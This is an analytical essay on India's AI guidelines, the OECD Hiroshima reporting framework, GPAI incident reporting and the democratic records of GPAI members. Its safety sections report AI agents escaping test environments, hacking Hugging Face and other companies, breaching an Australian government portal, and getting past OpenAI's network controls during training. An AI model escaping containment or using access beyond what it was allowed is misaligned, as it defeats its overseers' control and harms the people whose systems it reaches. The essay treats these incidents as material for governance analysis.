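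Economic growth was the other main reason. The committee wanted AI to raise productivity and create jobs, and it advised regulators to avoid licences and compulsory approvals unless they were necessary. It also acknowledged "constraints on regulatory capacity" and the lack of a single regulator for emerging technologies. Enforcing a law like the EU's would need a large staff. The ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, called the result a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation", as quoted in *India's New AI Governance Plan Is Much Ado About Nothing* (Tech Policy Press).

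India's position used to be less settled. The government told parliament in April 2023 that it was not considering a law on AI, but around the same time the IT ministry published plans for a Digital India Act that referred to the "regulation of high-risk AI systems". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the government had moved back and forth since 2022 between a hands-off approach and a more interventionist one. India ultimately kept to guidelines after considering an approach closer to the EU's.

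Amlan Mohanty, a lead author of the guidelines, told DW that the EU imposes strict obligations according to risk, while India's approach "favors self-regulation and voluntary measures". The two approaches differ in method as much as in values. India and the EU could both sincerely describe their approach as trustworthy AI in a joint statement.

The case for relying on existing laws has some gaps. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, one of the laws the committee relied on most, was not yet in force when the committee wrote, because the government still had to issue the detailed rules. For discrimination by AI hiring tools, the committee listed four statutes, which deal with disability, transgender people, wages, and certain castes and tribes, so a rejected applicant would have to find one that applied. The committee itself saw an "urgent need" to review the law for gaps, and gave the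 example of AI that reads medical scans, which someone could misuse to learn the sex of a foetus and arrange an illegal abortion.

The government says the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems" and that sectoral regulators keep their enforcement powers (Press Information Bureau, 2025). This is reassuring for a bank's customers, because the central bank can act against the bank, but less so for users of a general chatbot, which has no obvious sectoral regulator.

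The committee suggested that some voluntary measures could become compulsory as the industry matures, and its long-term plan includes new laws for emerging risks. If India follows this plan, it will base binding rules on its own experience of which voluntary schemes work, and the GPAI could contribute most by helping to design those schemes now.

### Standards and public purchasing

Technical standards are a less noticed route by which soft law could become binding. The AI Act's clause on marking AI content refers to the state of the art "as may be reflected in relevant technical standards", so a standard on watermarks could affect what the Act requires of companies.

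India already uses international standards heavily. The guidelines list 26 AI and data standards published by India's national standards body, and all 26 are Indian editions of texts from ISO and the IEC, the two main international standards organisations. They cover subjects such as risk management, data quality and how companies should organise their AI work. They are voluntary, but a regulator could later require banks or hospitals to comply with one. The Indian body's AI committee also helps write the international versions.

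This gives India more influence over detailed rules than it gets from either forum, since neither writes standards. On deepfakes, the guidelines call for a new committee of international experts to develop global standards for showing where a picture or video came from, rather than working through the GPAI. One of the GPAI experts who had written about detection works at Jadavpur University in Kolkata, but the guidelines don't cite the group's proposal.

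Public purchasing can turn a recommendation into a contractual duty without a new law. Biden's executive order asked officials to recommend how agencies should label AI output. Knott and colleagues point out that the order put no legal obligations on companies but did affect what the government bought. A supplier that wanted federal contracts would have had a reason to add labels, and might then have sold the same product to other customers. But a president can reverse an executive order much more easily than a statute, and Donald Trump reversed this one.

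India has not reached that point. The guidelines say that officials often lack the technical knowledge to judge the AI systems they buy, and recommend training. Trained officials could have a lot of influence over suppliers, because a ministry can refuse to pay for a system that fails a test. But "appropriate" transparency is very hard to enforce against a supplier, so their contracts would need more exact terms than the OECD AI Principles, such as a requirement to keep records of every decision for six months.

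## What do the two forums contribute to AI safety?

The two forums contribute to AI safety mainly by collecting and exchanging information. GPAI members support a scheme in which AI companies describe how they manage risk, and have approved a common format for reports on AI incidents. The India–EU council has connected public offices that could test models together, but ministers have not announced a joint test. When an OpenAI model got past its internet restrictions in September 2026, neither forum had the power to demand an explanation.

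### How the Hiroshima reporting framework works

The G7's 2023 code of conduct, developed through its Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), had no way of monitoring whether companies followed it. In March 2024, G7 ministers promised to create one with the OECD's help. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it in Paris in February 2025, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an independent review (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

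GPAI now helps to promote the framework, though it did not start it. In February 2026 GPAI ministers made wider participation one of their priorities. Only organisations based in an OECD country, a GPAI country or another country that adheres to the OECD AI Principles can file a report, which excludes companies based in China.

The questions cover seven themes:

1. Risk identification and evaluation: how the organisation looks for risks, including through testing.
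2. Risk management and information security: how it deals with security weaknesses and privacy incidents.
3. Transparency: what it publishes about its systems' abilities and limits.
4. Governance and incident management: who is responsible for risk, and how the organisation handles incidents.
5. Content authentication: how people can tell that they are dealing with AI or with something AI produced.
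6. Research and investment: what it does to advance AI safety.
7. Human and global interests: how it tries to spread the benefits of AI.

The first version had 39 open-ended questions and no page limit. In May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0, which combines tick-boxes with written answers and includes questions on AI agents. It also separates companies that develop models from those that build applications or use other companies' systems, so each can focus on the questions relevant to it, according to the OECD (2026).

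An organisation has to file at least once a year, answer every question and attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD publishes the answers in full. Under the rules in the *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they "will not assess or verify the substance" of the answers.

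The OECD displays the names and logos of organisations that file reports, but says that this doesn't endorse them or certify that they comply with the code. It can remove an organisation that misses its annual report, ignores a request for a further submission, gives inaccurate information or acts inconsistently with what it reported. Since OECD staff don't check the substance of the reports, they would usually have to learn about a false answer from someone else, such as a journalist or a regulator.

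### Who has filed

The OECD published 25 reports in 2025. Bogen and colleagues list the 24 organisations that had filed reports by late November. Nine were Japanese, seven were American, and the others came from Canada, Germany, Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea. None was Indian, although India had chaired the GPAI until the end of 2024.

Five of the most important AI developers took part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral did not. Microsoft's report was the longest, at 60 pages. Anthropic's had 10 pages, and the one from Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea had 14. Page counts are a poor guide to quality, however, because about a third of the organisations linked extensively to documents elsewhere.

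More than 50 organisations pledged to file under version 2.0, including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and the Indian company Infosys. Anthropic, Meta and xAI were not among them, though organisations can file without pledging. The OECD received 31 reports between June and September 2026, according to its *Inside AI risk management*, which was more than in all of 2025 but well short of the number of pledges. Organisations must file by 15 January 2027 to be included in the OECD's next full analysis.

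Meta and xAI do accept some voluntary commitments. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that both signed a White House accord on "super intelligence" in September 2026 that promises several layers of controls and audits. The two companies may see more benefit in cooperating with the US government than in answering an OECD questionnaire. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of even the 17 organisations that helped develop the framework filed a report.

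### What the reports reveal about testing, incidents and agents

In the 2025 reports, companies described how they tested their systems but rarely gave error rates or test scores. The methods included safety evaluations, such as tests for dangerous abilities, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Many companies also did not distinguish between what they already did and what they were planning or trying out.

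Bogen and colleagues attribute part of this to the questions, many of which asked, in effect, whether an organisation did something, so a company could answer truthfully without explaining how. The companies under the most public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than smaller ones, relying on links to their own policies. Those pages can change after a company submits its report, which makes it harder to compare reports from year to year.

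The questions on incidents are similarly limited because they cover an organisation's arrangements for handling incidents. A company can describe who investigates a failure and who informs customers without listing the failures it had that year. This description helps a business choose a supplier, but a government couldn't use it to count incidents or notice that several companies had the same problem.

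The 2026 reports contain more on agents. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations build or use agents, for purposes including customer service, legal research and healthcare. Twenty of the 26 described specific ways of identifying the risks of agents, and 16 explained how they managed those risks over a system's life.

Only eight of the 26 described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can access and the other systems it connects to. A model that is harmless in a chat window can be dangerous when it has a company's passwords. One business with fewer than ten employees reported checking what each tool "could do without human action", so this kind of assessment doesn't always need a large safety team. The other 18 may also assess the whole system without reporting it.

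### How much the questions overlap with EU rules

In June 2026 CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, compared version 2.0 with the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice and found that 80% of the questions concern matters that the EU rules also cover. Of these, 58% align strongly or partly with the EU requirements, according to *Bridging frameworks*, a post by Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter on the OECD's blog.

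The 58% applies only to the 80% of questions that concern subjects covered by EU rules, so about 46% of all the questions align strongly or partly with those rules. About a third concern the same subjects but align less closely, and the remaining fifth fall outside the EU rules.

This overlap makes filing easier for a company that already complies with EU law. If the company has documented its risk assessments for the European AI Office, it can reuse much of that evidence in its Hiroshima report. A company outside Europe could also use the questionnaire to prepare to sell there, although it would still have to find out what the EU requires on the subjects with weak or no alignment.

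The mapping compares questions with legal requirements, so it can't show whether the answers would satisfy a regulator. Suppose a company has to assess the risk that its model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. For the Hiroshima report, it could summarise its method in two paragraphs. The European AI Office could ask for the results and the reasons behind them. The mapping would still match the two because they cover the same subject.

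The Hiroshima reports are public, which gives them an advantage over much of the EU's process. A researcher in Nairobi or a hospital in Pune can read what a developer says about its safety work without asking a European regulator for files.

### Can anyone compare companies that describe themselves?

Companies that complete the common questionnaire argue that it gives them a reason to improve. Paula Goldman of the software company Salesforce makes this case in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. She sees conflicting national rules as a major obstacle to responsible AI and wants companies to have a common language for explaining their safeguards. Salesforce contributed to version 2.0, so she was assessing a scheme her own company had helped design.

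The independent review offers some support for her view. Filling in the questionnaire can bring together staff who rarely work together, expose gaps in a company's policies and settle who is responsible for what. Business customers can also use the answers to question a supplier. These benefits don't require the OECD to verify anything, since a company that finds a gap while writing its report can close it even if nobody checks.

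The case for comparison is weaker, because Version 2.0 makes it easier to compare what companies say they do but not how well they do it. Two developers might both tick a box to say that they test their models for dangerous abilities before release, even if one spends two days on the tests and the other spends two months and uses outside specialists. The two would look equally careful from the tick-boxes, and the written answers would reveal the difference only if both companies chose to give these details.

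Companies also have mixed views on having their reports compared. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 organisations that had filed reports and found objections to a proposal to rank or score the reports. A careful company would benefit from a ranking that customers trusted, but one with weak safeguards would have reason to stay out. Because the scheme is voluntary, a strict ranking could make the reports more informative but leave fewer companies willing to file them.

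Bogen and colleagues propose a compromise in which companies would state whether an outsider had audited any part of the report, who did it and what they found. They also want the reports to include more numbers, and suggest that governments consider good reports when buying AI. That last change would probably have the most effect, because a company could lose a contract by not filing. Buyers would then need to check the answers that mattered to their decision, because the OECD doesn't check them.

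The EU's rules don't fully solve the problem of self-description either. In an open letter to EU leaders, CeSIA and other groups complained that the most demanding duties under those rules rest on companies' own declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to develop the ability to verify claims about computing power and test results. The EU at least has the legal means to do so, since it can order an evaluation of a model and impose fines, whereas the OECD's main sanction is to remove a company's logo from a web page.

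### The GPAI's work on incidents and agents

The GPAI's most specific contribution to safety is its common format for incident reports. With the same 29 items of information, a regulator in Seoul could compare a failure there with one in São Paulo. But someone has to fill in the form. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, identify seven things that the designers of a reporting system must decide:

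- what the system is for
- who reports, and to whom
- which types of incident it covers
- whether it covers only actual harm or also events that could have caused harm
- how to enforce reporting
- whether people can report anonymously
- what happens after a report

The GPAI's reporting format helps determine what a report contains and, through the OECD's definition of an incident, which types of event it covers. It leaves most other decisions to governments, so it will lead to few reports until they decide who has to use it.

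The OECD also tracks incidents itself, using news coverage. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* finds emerging patterns in synthetic media, privacy, cyberattacks and health. News is a reasonable source for deepfake scams, whose victims can talk to reporters, but a poor one for failures inside AI companies. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. A database built on news could not have recorded the incident before then.

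The distinction between actual and possible harm matters especially for advanced models. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a hazard, not an incident. A model that escapes from a test environment and does no damage is therefore a hazard, though it may reveal more about future danger than a minor incident does. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends that governments require reports on such near misses, including those during training or internal use. The GPAI could help by agreeing on a format for these reports.

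Reports on agents also need technical evidence that a user or a journalist wouldn't have. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes looking for three kinds of cause: features of the system, such as its training data; its circumstances, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page; and errors in the agent's reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these causes apart, investigators need logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and information about its tools. The GPAI approved its reporting format before the agent incidents of 2026, so a revision could draw on them.

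The GPAI's other work on agents is mainly research. Besides its paper on agentic AI, the OECD has published a report, based on interviews with people who build and use agents, on problems including human oversight and how agents interact with one another. The report can help a ministry understand what to regulate, but neither it nor the Hiroshima reports can show how often a particular company's agents break their rules.

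### What India could learn from the EU's Code of Practice

The European AI Office and its Indian counterparts could use their link for more detailed safety work. The Code of Practice is probably the most useful subject for the European office to raise. Under the Code, developers of the most powerful models are to document serious incidents and report them to the European AI Office, work with independent evaluators, and protect their models against theft and tampering, including by their own staff (WilmerHale, *Another EU AI Act Milestone*, 2025).

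Indian officials could learn from how a voluntary code works in practice, since India prefers voluntary measures. They would want to know, for example, which incidents companies report, how long a useful evaluation takes and what a small regulator can realistically check.

But exchanging information can't give India the legal backing that the Code has in the EU. Companies follow the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the European AI Office can take action against companies that don't comply with the Act. An Indian copy would have no general AI law behind it. The Office would probably also have to withhold companies' confidential reports, so Indian officials would learn more about its methods than about particular models.

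Ministers have not reported any exchange on the Code. Even a short joint note on how to classify incidents would be a more concrete safety result than any they have announced.

### An example: OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI had several safety problems before this incident. In July 2026, its agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and was introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

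Four days later, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. It was supposed to practise searching on a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network controls (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. It was the company's second (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, 2026).

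| | What OpenAI had to do | What the body would receive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPAI | Nothing | News coverage, through the OECD's incident database |
| India–EU council | Nothing | Nothing, unless the European AI Office chose to raise the case with India |
| Hiroshima framework | Nothing at the time | An account of its incident management in an annual report, if OpenAI filed one |
| EU AI Act | Report the event without undue delay if it was a "serious incident", and answer the regulator's questions | A report if the event qualified, and otherwise whatever the European AI Office asked for |

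Any government could have used the GPAI's incident format to ask OpenAI for a report, but the GPAI couldn't have asked for one itself. If the agent's visit to the chatbot did no harm, it would also have been a hazard, not an incident, under the OECD's definitions.

The Hiroshima framework could have produced more information, but it would have come later. OpenAI had pledged to file under version 2.0. The OECD may ask for an extra submission between annual reports, or for supporting information that it doesn't publish. OpenAI could have refused, but it would have risked losing its place on the OECD's list.

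The case also shows that self-reporting can fail even when the company is honest. OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that its monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. If it had described those safeguards in a Hiroshima report in August, it could have attested in good faith that the description was accurate. An outside expert with access to the network might have found the gap, but an OECD official would not have found it by checking that the links worked.

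The EU AI Act comes closest to imposing a duty to report, but it may not have applied. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report "serious incidents". Fischer and Presta say this category arguably excludes even the Hugging Face attack. That attack caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights or serious damage to property. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. A visit to a public chatbot during training would be even harder to fit into the category. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes wider uncertainty about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing at all.

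OpenAI's conduct in other cases shows how much the uncertainty matters. It notified the European AI Office of the Hugging Face attack, but the office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. OpenAI did not formally report another incident, known as RubyGems, according to a Commission spokesperson quoted in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

Even without a duty to report, the European AI Office could have investigated the September case. It gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Uuk reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed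 in response. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed out in September that the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

OpenAI paused by its own decision, not because of any of these arrangements, and published an account of the incident within a week. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing this kind of advanced training. Neither forum has a rule that would make this a requirement for OpenAI's competitors.

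### The safety work that neither forum does

Four functions that governments would need in order to control dangerous models are missing from both forums:

- **Testing models.** The GPAI's catalogue lists tools that others can use for testing, and India and the EU have named testing as a subject for cooperation. Neither forum runs tests of its own, which government safety institutes do in several countries.
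- **Setting danger thresholds.** A threshold would specify, for example, how much help with a biological weapon a model could give before its developer had to add safeguards or stop. The OECD AI Principles call only for systems to pose no "unreasonable" risk, and the India–EU statements are no more precise.
- **Inspecting developers.** Neither forum can send inspectors to a company, question its engineers or obtain its internal records. The OECD's requests for supporting information apply only to organisations that have volunteered to file a Hiroshima report.
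- **Requiring incident reports.** The GPAI has a format but no duty to use it, and the India–EU council has neither.

Some US states have begun to set their own rules for reporting AI incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will give them 72 hours. All three states define such incidents narrowly, and Fischer and Presta found no escape by an AI agent that had clearly met the definition. According to GovAI, California officials concluded that the Hugging Face attack did not meet it.

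The US government has also moved quickly, though without a federal law. In October 2026 a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The day after the task force's first formal meeting, three US agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

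The GPAI's members designed it to advise governments, so it would be unfair to blame it for not doing other work. Any one member could now block an attempt to add inspections. Some members seem to want another body for that purpose. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway, both GPAI members, have led a call for an international body to monitor AI safety, with support from 20 other countries and the EU.

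A more modest addition would suit the GPAI better. Members could agree on a contact point in each country and use their common format to pass on urgent reports, including near misses. When an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the company waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. Australia belongs to the GPAI, but none of the six projects that ministers emphasised in February 2026 would have given it an earlier warning. Under this arrangement, companies could still stay silent, but a government that learned of an incident could alert the others the same day.

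## What do the two forums do for democratic values?

The GPAI and the India–EU council both appeal to democratic values, but no known public record shows either one challenging a member for using AI to watch, police or silence people. Two independent ratings class 39 of the GPAI's 46 member countries as democratic or free. The other seven include India, which has chaired the GPAI, and Saudi Arabia, which joined in February 2026 and imprisons people for social media posts.

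### What members have promised

The fullest commitment is in the OECD AI Principles. Under the second principle, "AI actors" should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values throughout a system's life. The OECD lists some of these values, including non-discrimination, freedom, dignity, privacy and labour rights. Since 2024, AI actors have also been expected to act against misinformation that AI amplifies, as long as this respects freedom of expression.

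An AI actor is anyone who plays an active part in an AI system's lifecycle, including an organisation that only uses the system. The principle therefore covers a police force with facial recognition cameras and a ministry that uses software to find forbidden posts. But the half of the text written for governments covers investment, data, skills and cooperation, and contains no recommendation on surveillance or censorship.

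Accepting the Principles is weak evidence that a government is democratic, because they don't define democratic values and their list of values leaves out elections, opposition parties and a free press. An unelected government can accept the text without contradicting any specific line. Egypt had accepted it by December 2023, according to the OECD, and in 2019 China was among the G20 governments that welcomed principles drawn from it.

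GPAI requires that a joining country's work on responsible AI be "grounded in human rights", but this condition doesn't mention democracy. In the summary of their February 2026 meeting, GPAI ministers wanted to expand "on the basis of shared values" and referred to the OECD AI Principles, but they mentioned neither human rights nor democracy by name.

India and the EU refer to democracy more explicitly, but mostly to describe themselves. In their 2025 joint statement, published by the EEAS, they call themselves "two large and vibrant democracies" with shared values and pluralistic societies, and therefore natural partners. Neither side promises anything in that sentence. They mention human rights once, when they agree to connect their digital public infrastructure, such as online identity and payment systems, in ways that respect those rights and protect personal data.

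### The 2020 case for a club of democracies

The US government justified joining the GPAI in 2020 as a way for democracies to shape AI before China did. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology chief, made this argument in *The Wall Street Journal* the day before G7 ministers were due to agree on the launch. In the White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), he wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was reportedly using AI to find and punish critics of its response to COVID-19. He said countries faced a "stark choice" about which vision of AI would prevail, so the G7 would launch the GPAI "together with other democratic countries".

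Kratsios told Fox News that China's use of AI was in "dramatic conflict" with Western values (*US technology chief warns China twisting AI to target critics*). The GPAI's role would be to encourage technologies that respect privacy and civil liberties, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China* (2020).

Wright (2020) made a less partisan version of the case in *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Norms*, written for the National Endowment for Democracy, a US foundation. Wright accepted that surveillance can do good, since factory inspections and the fight against COVID-19 depended on monitoring people. But Wright argued that AI could make large collections of data much more valuable, and that authoritarian governments were ready to shape global surveillance to suit themselves. Democracies therefore had to strengthen their own norms and hold those who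 use the technology to account.

The argument holds only if the club can set norms and its members follow them at home. The White House weakened the case for the first condition, because Kratsios had also insisted that the GPAI not set standards or make policy. A page on the Hungarian government's *Artificial intelligence can serve democracy* suggests a motive, reporting that the White House disliked Europe's plan to write rules for AI. Washington seems to have wanted an alliance that would oppose Chinese practices but couldn't produce regulations for American companies.

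### How two indices rate the members

Freedom House, a US non-profit organisation, scores countries on 25 questions, such as whether the last national election was free and fair. Its analysts give each question up to four points, with a maximum of 40 for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. They give more weight to practice than to law, and then defend their scores before staff and outside advisers. Freedom House weights the two totals equally to rate each country Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Freedom House (2026) used 134 analysts and 28 advisers for its latest edition and admits that some subjectivity is unavoidable.

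V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, collects ratings from more than 4,200 scholars and other experts on over 600 features of political life. It also estimates how uncertain its results are. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, use the data to sort countries into four groups:

- Liberal democracies have free and fair elections, and courts and legislatures that restrain the government.
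- Electoral democracies have free and fair elections but weaker restraints.
- Electoral autocracies hold multiparty elections without enough freedom to make them fair.
- Closed autocracies have no multiparty elections for the executive.

By this measure, the GPAI has 25 liberal democracies, 14 electoral democracies and seven autocracies. Freedom House's *Countries and Territories* rates all 39 democracies Free and all seven autocracies Partly Free or Not Free. It scores internet freedom separately, which is more closely related to the uses of AI at issue here.

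| Member | V-Dem group, 2025 | Freedom House score and status | Internet freedom, out of 100 | Place in the GPAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hungary | Electoral autocracy | 65, Partly Free | 69 | OECD member |
| India | Electoral autocracy | 62, Partly Free | 51 | Founder; lead chair in 2024 |
| Mexico | Electoral autocracy, but close to the line | 58, Partly Free | 61 | Founder |
| Serbia | Electoral autocracy | 53, Partly Free | 67 | Co-chair in 2025 |
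| Singapore | Electoral autocracy | 48, Partly Free | 53 | Founder; co-chair in 2026 |
| Türkiye | Electoral autocracy | 32, Not Free | 31 | OECD member |
| Saudi Arabia | Closed autocracy | 9, Not Free | 25 | Joined in 2026 |

GPAI's membership is much more democratic than the world as a whole, where V-Dem counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. It includes 25 of the 31 liberal democracies and only one of the 35 closed autocracies. But three of its seven autocracies helped found the partnership, and since the merger one of its leaders has always come from a country that V-Dem now rates as an autocracy.

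The United States argued for a club of democracies, but its own score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in 2025. This was the largest one-year fall in the country's history. V-Dem no longer counts it as a liberal democracy, although Freedom House still rates it Free, with 81 points.

Indian officials reject such ratings. The Indian prime minister's council of economic advisers reviewed three indices, including these two, and called them "almost entirely perception-based" (EAC-PM, 2023). It also warned that they feed into World Bank indicators that affect a country's credit rating. Foreign minister S. Jaishankar dismissed the organisations behind two critical reports as "self-appointed custodians of the world" (quoted in Firstpost, *'Hypocrisy of self-appointed custodians'*). The Indian magazine Open objected to "neat, watertight" labels (*Assembly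 Elections 2026*, 2026).

Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators share the complaint about labels. In a commentary printed with the 2026 report, they wrote that the dividing lines between groups are arbitrary and that the report overstates the global decline, though they stand by the data. The two indices can also disagree sharply. Nord and colleagues list Slovenia among the worst offenders of the past decade for growing media censorship, while Freedom House gives it 97 points. Both indices rely on experts who probably read much of the same news, so their agreement on the seven is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be.

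This matters most for India. According to Mathrubhumi (2026), V-Dem cites falling freedom of expression, harassment of critical journalists and pressure on civil society. The Wire reports that Freedom House gives similar reasons and adds the persecution of Muslims. Someone could accept all of that and still think "autocracy" is the wrong word for a country with competitive elections. No plausible change of method would alter the result for Saudi Arabia.

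### Saudi Arabia's admission

Freedom House gives Saudi Arabia 9 points out of 100, the same score as China, the subject of the 2020 argument. The king's government holds no national elections. In *Freedom House*, a summary of the 2026 findings, the rights group Sanad adds that the authorities rely on extensive surveillance, treat dissent as a crime, and issued new rules on social media content in September 2025.

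Saudi Arabia punishes online speech severely. The 2024 edition of Freedom House's *Saudi Arabia* reported decades-long prison sentences for peaceful posts and one death sentence for online activity. The next edition cites reports that a cartoonist, Mohammed al-Ghamdi, was sentenced to 23 years and that a court had commuted a death sentence for social media posts. According to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Saudi Arabia 2025*, in May 2025 a court sentenced Ahmed al-Doush, a British national, to ten years, later reduced to eight, after interrogations about his posts and his alleged link to a critic in exile.

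Pressure on online speech continued after the kingdom joined the GPAI. In April 2026, two months after ministers welcomed it, the kingdom asked Meta to restrict 144 accounts and pages, according to Sanad's *Amnesty International*. Amnesty also concluded that the authorities had arrested at least three foreigners over posts about the war in the region.

The official case for Saudi Arabia's membership rests on geography as well as the policies it had sent to the OECD. According to Zawya, Abdullah Alghamdi, who runs the Saudi data and AI authority, said that joining showed the kingdom's leadership in responsible AI and would help extend the monitoring of AI risks to the Middle East. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026) similarly presents membership as a step in shaping global AI governance. The regional argument has some force, because the partnership has few other members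 in the Middle East from which to learn about AI incidents.

Defenders could also point to signs of change. *Still Not Free*, a report by the Saudi rights group ALQST, records that the authorities released scores of prisoners of conscience early in 2025. But most of them remained under travel bans, and many other prisoners stayed in jail.

The authority that represents Saudi Arabia in the GPAI has little independence from the government whose use of AI most needs checking. A royal decree created it in 2019, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it, according to Indiplomacy.

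Rights groups expect Saudi investment in AI to make matters worse. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights warns that funding Humain, a state-linked AI company, will further restrict online debate unless someone first checks the effects on human rights. In its *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 15*, the US-based Human Rights Foundation raised the same worry about Humain's partnership with the French developer Mistral. These warnings concern future use, and the court cases don't establish that the authorities used AI to find the posts.

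Whether Saudi Arabia met the GPAI's condition depends on how one reads it. A narrow reading requires an applicant's AI policies to refer to human rights and its officials to promote those rights abroad, which Saudi Arabia could plausibly satisfy. A fuller reading also requires that people be able to use those rights against an AI system. A resident of Riyadh who posted evidence that police software had picked out the wrong person would be taking a serious risk, and without such complaints a government's promise of human oversight is very hard to check. Saudi Arabia's admission is hard to defend on the fuller reading, which is closer to the OECD AI Principles, under which people harmed by a system should be able to challenge its output.

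### The search for a case against a member

There have been many cases to raise. In March 2020, three months before the GPAI was launched with India's help, India's home minister, Amit Shah, told parliament that police had used facial recognition to identify more than 1,100 people after riots in Delhi. The software compared footage with photographs from voter and driving-licence records, which people had supplied for other purposes.

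EU states offer examples too. In March 2025, less than a month after India and the EU had called themselves vibrant democracies in New Delhi, Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed a ban on Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. France, which funds one of the GPAI's expert centres, passed a law in 2023 that let police test software for spotting unusual events in camera footage, including at the Paris Olympics. The French law is much milder because it ruled out facial recognition and set a time limit, but members committed to privacy might still want to discuss it.

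No such case has come to light in either forum's published records. The ministers' summary from New Delhi, which welcomed Saudi Arabia, doesn't comment on any member's conduct, and neither does the 2025 India–EU statement. The India–EU council did discuss grievances in detail at its 2025 meeting, but they were about trade, such as the approval of European plant products and Indian fish farms.

Public silence doesn't prove that no one objected in private. Delegates may have questioned Saudi Arabia's application in closed meetings, and India and the EU have a separate human rights dialogue where diplomats can bring up policing. A technical forum also has good reasons to avoid accusations. For example, an Indian official who expects a lecture on facial recognition may stop sharing information about AI incidents.

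Still, the GPAI's structure makes a public challenge to a member very unlikely, because a report that named a member would need that member's consent. The format for reporting AI incidents could record a wrongful arrest caused by facial recognition, but no government has to fill it in. The OECD also reviews how countries carry out the Principles. Its first report, in 2024, concluded that adherents were implementing them. The next is due by May 2029 and would be a good place to ask every government how its police use AI.

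### Values as an entry test

A real entry test can give governments that want the prestige of membership a reason to pass a privacy law or restrain their police before they apply. Members should also vet applicants carefully because, in a forum that decides by consensus, a government that wants weak language on surveillance can block anything stronger. Supporters of this view can cite the 39 members with good ratings as evidence that the GPAI is still mostly a group of democracies.

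However, the GPAI has never applied such a test to most of its members. Many, including Hungary, joined through the 2024 merger with the OECD. Hungary and Türkiye, which was already a member, would both have difficulty passing a strict test today, but the published rules provide no review. Applying a strict test only to newcomers would hold poorer countries to a standard from which richer ones are exempt. Extending it to all members would put India's membership at risk, and without India the GPAI would lose much of its claim to represent more than the rich world.

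After the Saudi decision, members would also struggle to justify turning away another applicant with a poor record on free speech.

### Values as a common language

Another view is that the words are useful because different kinds of governments have accepted them. The best precedent is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a non-binding text in which the Soviet Union agreed to respect human rights. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague quoted it against their own governments, and Western diplomats used later meetings to raise the cases of individual prisoners. On this view, Saudi Arabia's acceptance of the OECD AI Principles gives other governments a standard to cite when they discuss AI with Saudi officials.

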